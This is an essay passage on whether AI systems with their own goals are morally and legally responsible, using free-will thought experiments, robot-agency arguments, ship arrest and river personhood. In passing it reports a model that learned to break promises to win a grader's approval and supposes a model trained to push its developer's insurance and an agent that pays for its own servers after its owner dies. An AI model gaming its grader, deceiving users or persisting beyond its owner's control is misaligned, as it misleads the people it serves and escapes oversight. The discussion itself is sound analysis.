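A defender of the instrument view could reply that the developers still control the grader and can use it to steer the model. That is true during training, and the drop from 87% to 9% suggests that it can work very well. But developers can steer a model that doesn't share their goals, just as a farmer can use a carrot to lead a donkey that has no interest in getting turnips to market.

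### Agents made to order

Philosophers of free will have invented several cases in which someone creates or manipulates a person to make them act in a certain way. Alfred Mele's case (*Free Will and Luck*, 2006) is set in a universe where the past and the laws of nature determine everything. A goddess called Diana assembles a zygote atom by atom because she knows it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do a particular thing thirty years later. Ernie is sane and thoughtful, and he decides for himself to do it. Many people feel he still isn't responsible for it.

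In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), Derk Pereboom describes four versions of a murder by Professor Plum, who always reasons selfishly and decides to kill. In the first version, neuroscientists control his reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, his family and community strictly trained him to reason this way. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a universe where everything has prior causes. Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in the first version, and that no difference between successive versions is big enough to make him responsible in any of the others.

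Some critics reason in the other direction and hold Plum responsible in all four cases. Others look for a difference between the cases, most obviously between manipulation by neuroscientists and an ordinary upbringing.

In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that even a robot with every ability that moral agency requires wouldn't be responsible, because its engineers gave it the values it acts on. The argument has some force, but children don't choose their first values either. A robot that later examined its values and changed some of them would be harder to distinguish from an adult in this respect.

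Even if Hakli and Mäkelä are right about the robot, its acts don't automatically belong to its creator. Diana is responsible for what Ernie does because she knew he would do it and made him for that purpose. Pereboom also considered replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that had no designer. He thought Plum would be no more responsible in that version, even though there would be no manipulator to blame.

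Suppose a developer trains a model to recommend the developer's own insurance whenever a customer asks for neutral advice. Like Diana in Mele's zygote argument, the developer intended the specific behavior it produced, so the bad advice is the developer's own doing in every sense. OpenAI did not intend o3 to learn to break promises for the grader's approval. It may still have been careless, but that would be a different charge from intending the model to lie.

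### Ships, rivers and legal persons

If a system can have goals that nobody gave it, one possible response is to make it a legal person that answers for itself. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) think that asking what an AI system really is will not help with this decision. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities assign because it is useful. They argue that the bundle can be split, so a system could sign contracts and face penalties without being conscious or having a vote.

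Leibo and colleagues' main example is an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. When it eventually harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. Under maritime law, a court can already arrest a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, then sell it to pay the claim. They suggest that a court could likewise seize an agent's funds or "arrest" its software. New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personhood in 2017 for a different reason, to recognize the local Māori people's relationship with it as an ancestor. Some families or communities might one day want comparable protection for an AI system that has preserved their history.

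The comparison with ships is helpful but limited, because a ship is valuable and hard to copy, while an agent could have an empty account and a hundred copies of itself on other servers. A claimant who has a ship arrested can also still sue its owner if the owner turns up. Personhood for AI agents would avoid much of the danger that Bryson and Leo XIV describe if it likewise left the owner liable, but it would create that danger if it replaced the owner's liability.

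Some legislatures have rejected legal personhood for AI. Idaho banned it in 2022. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that also covers animals, plants and bodies of water, so it would rule out the kind of personhood that New Zealand gave the Whanganui River. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons", but by 2020 it considered legal personality for AI unnecessary. These decisions concern legal status and don't show that AI systems have no goals, since a horse has goals without being a legal person.

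A developer would be no less answerable for a system that had goals of its own. Shareholders usually don't have to pay a company's debts, but that is because legislatures chose to limit their liability, not because companies have goals. The law has often been stricter about creatures that do pursue their own ends. In much of the United States, someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the injuries it causes, however careful they were. The keeper didn't give the tiger its aims and doesn't want it to hurt anyone, but is liable for choosing to keep an animal whose aims are known to be dangerous. A developer that finds its model putting the grader's approval ahead of its users' interests has learned something similar about the model, and would need a better reason to release it than before.
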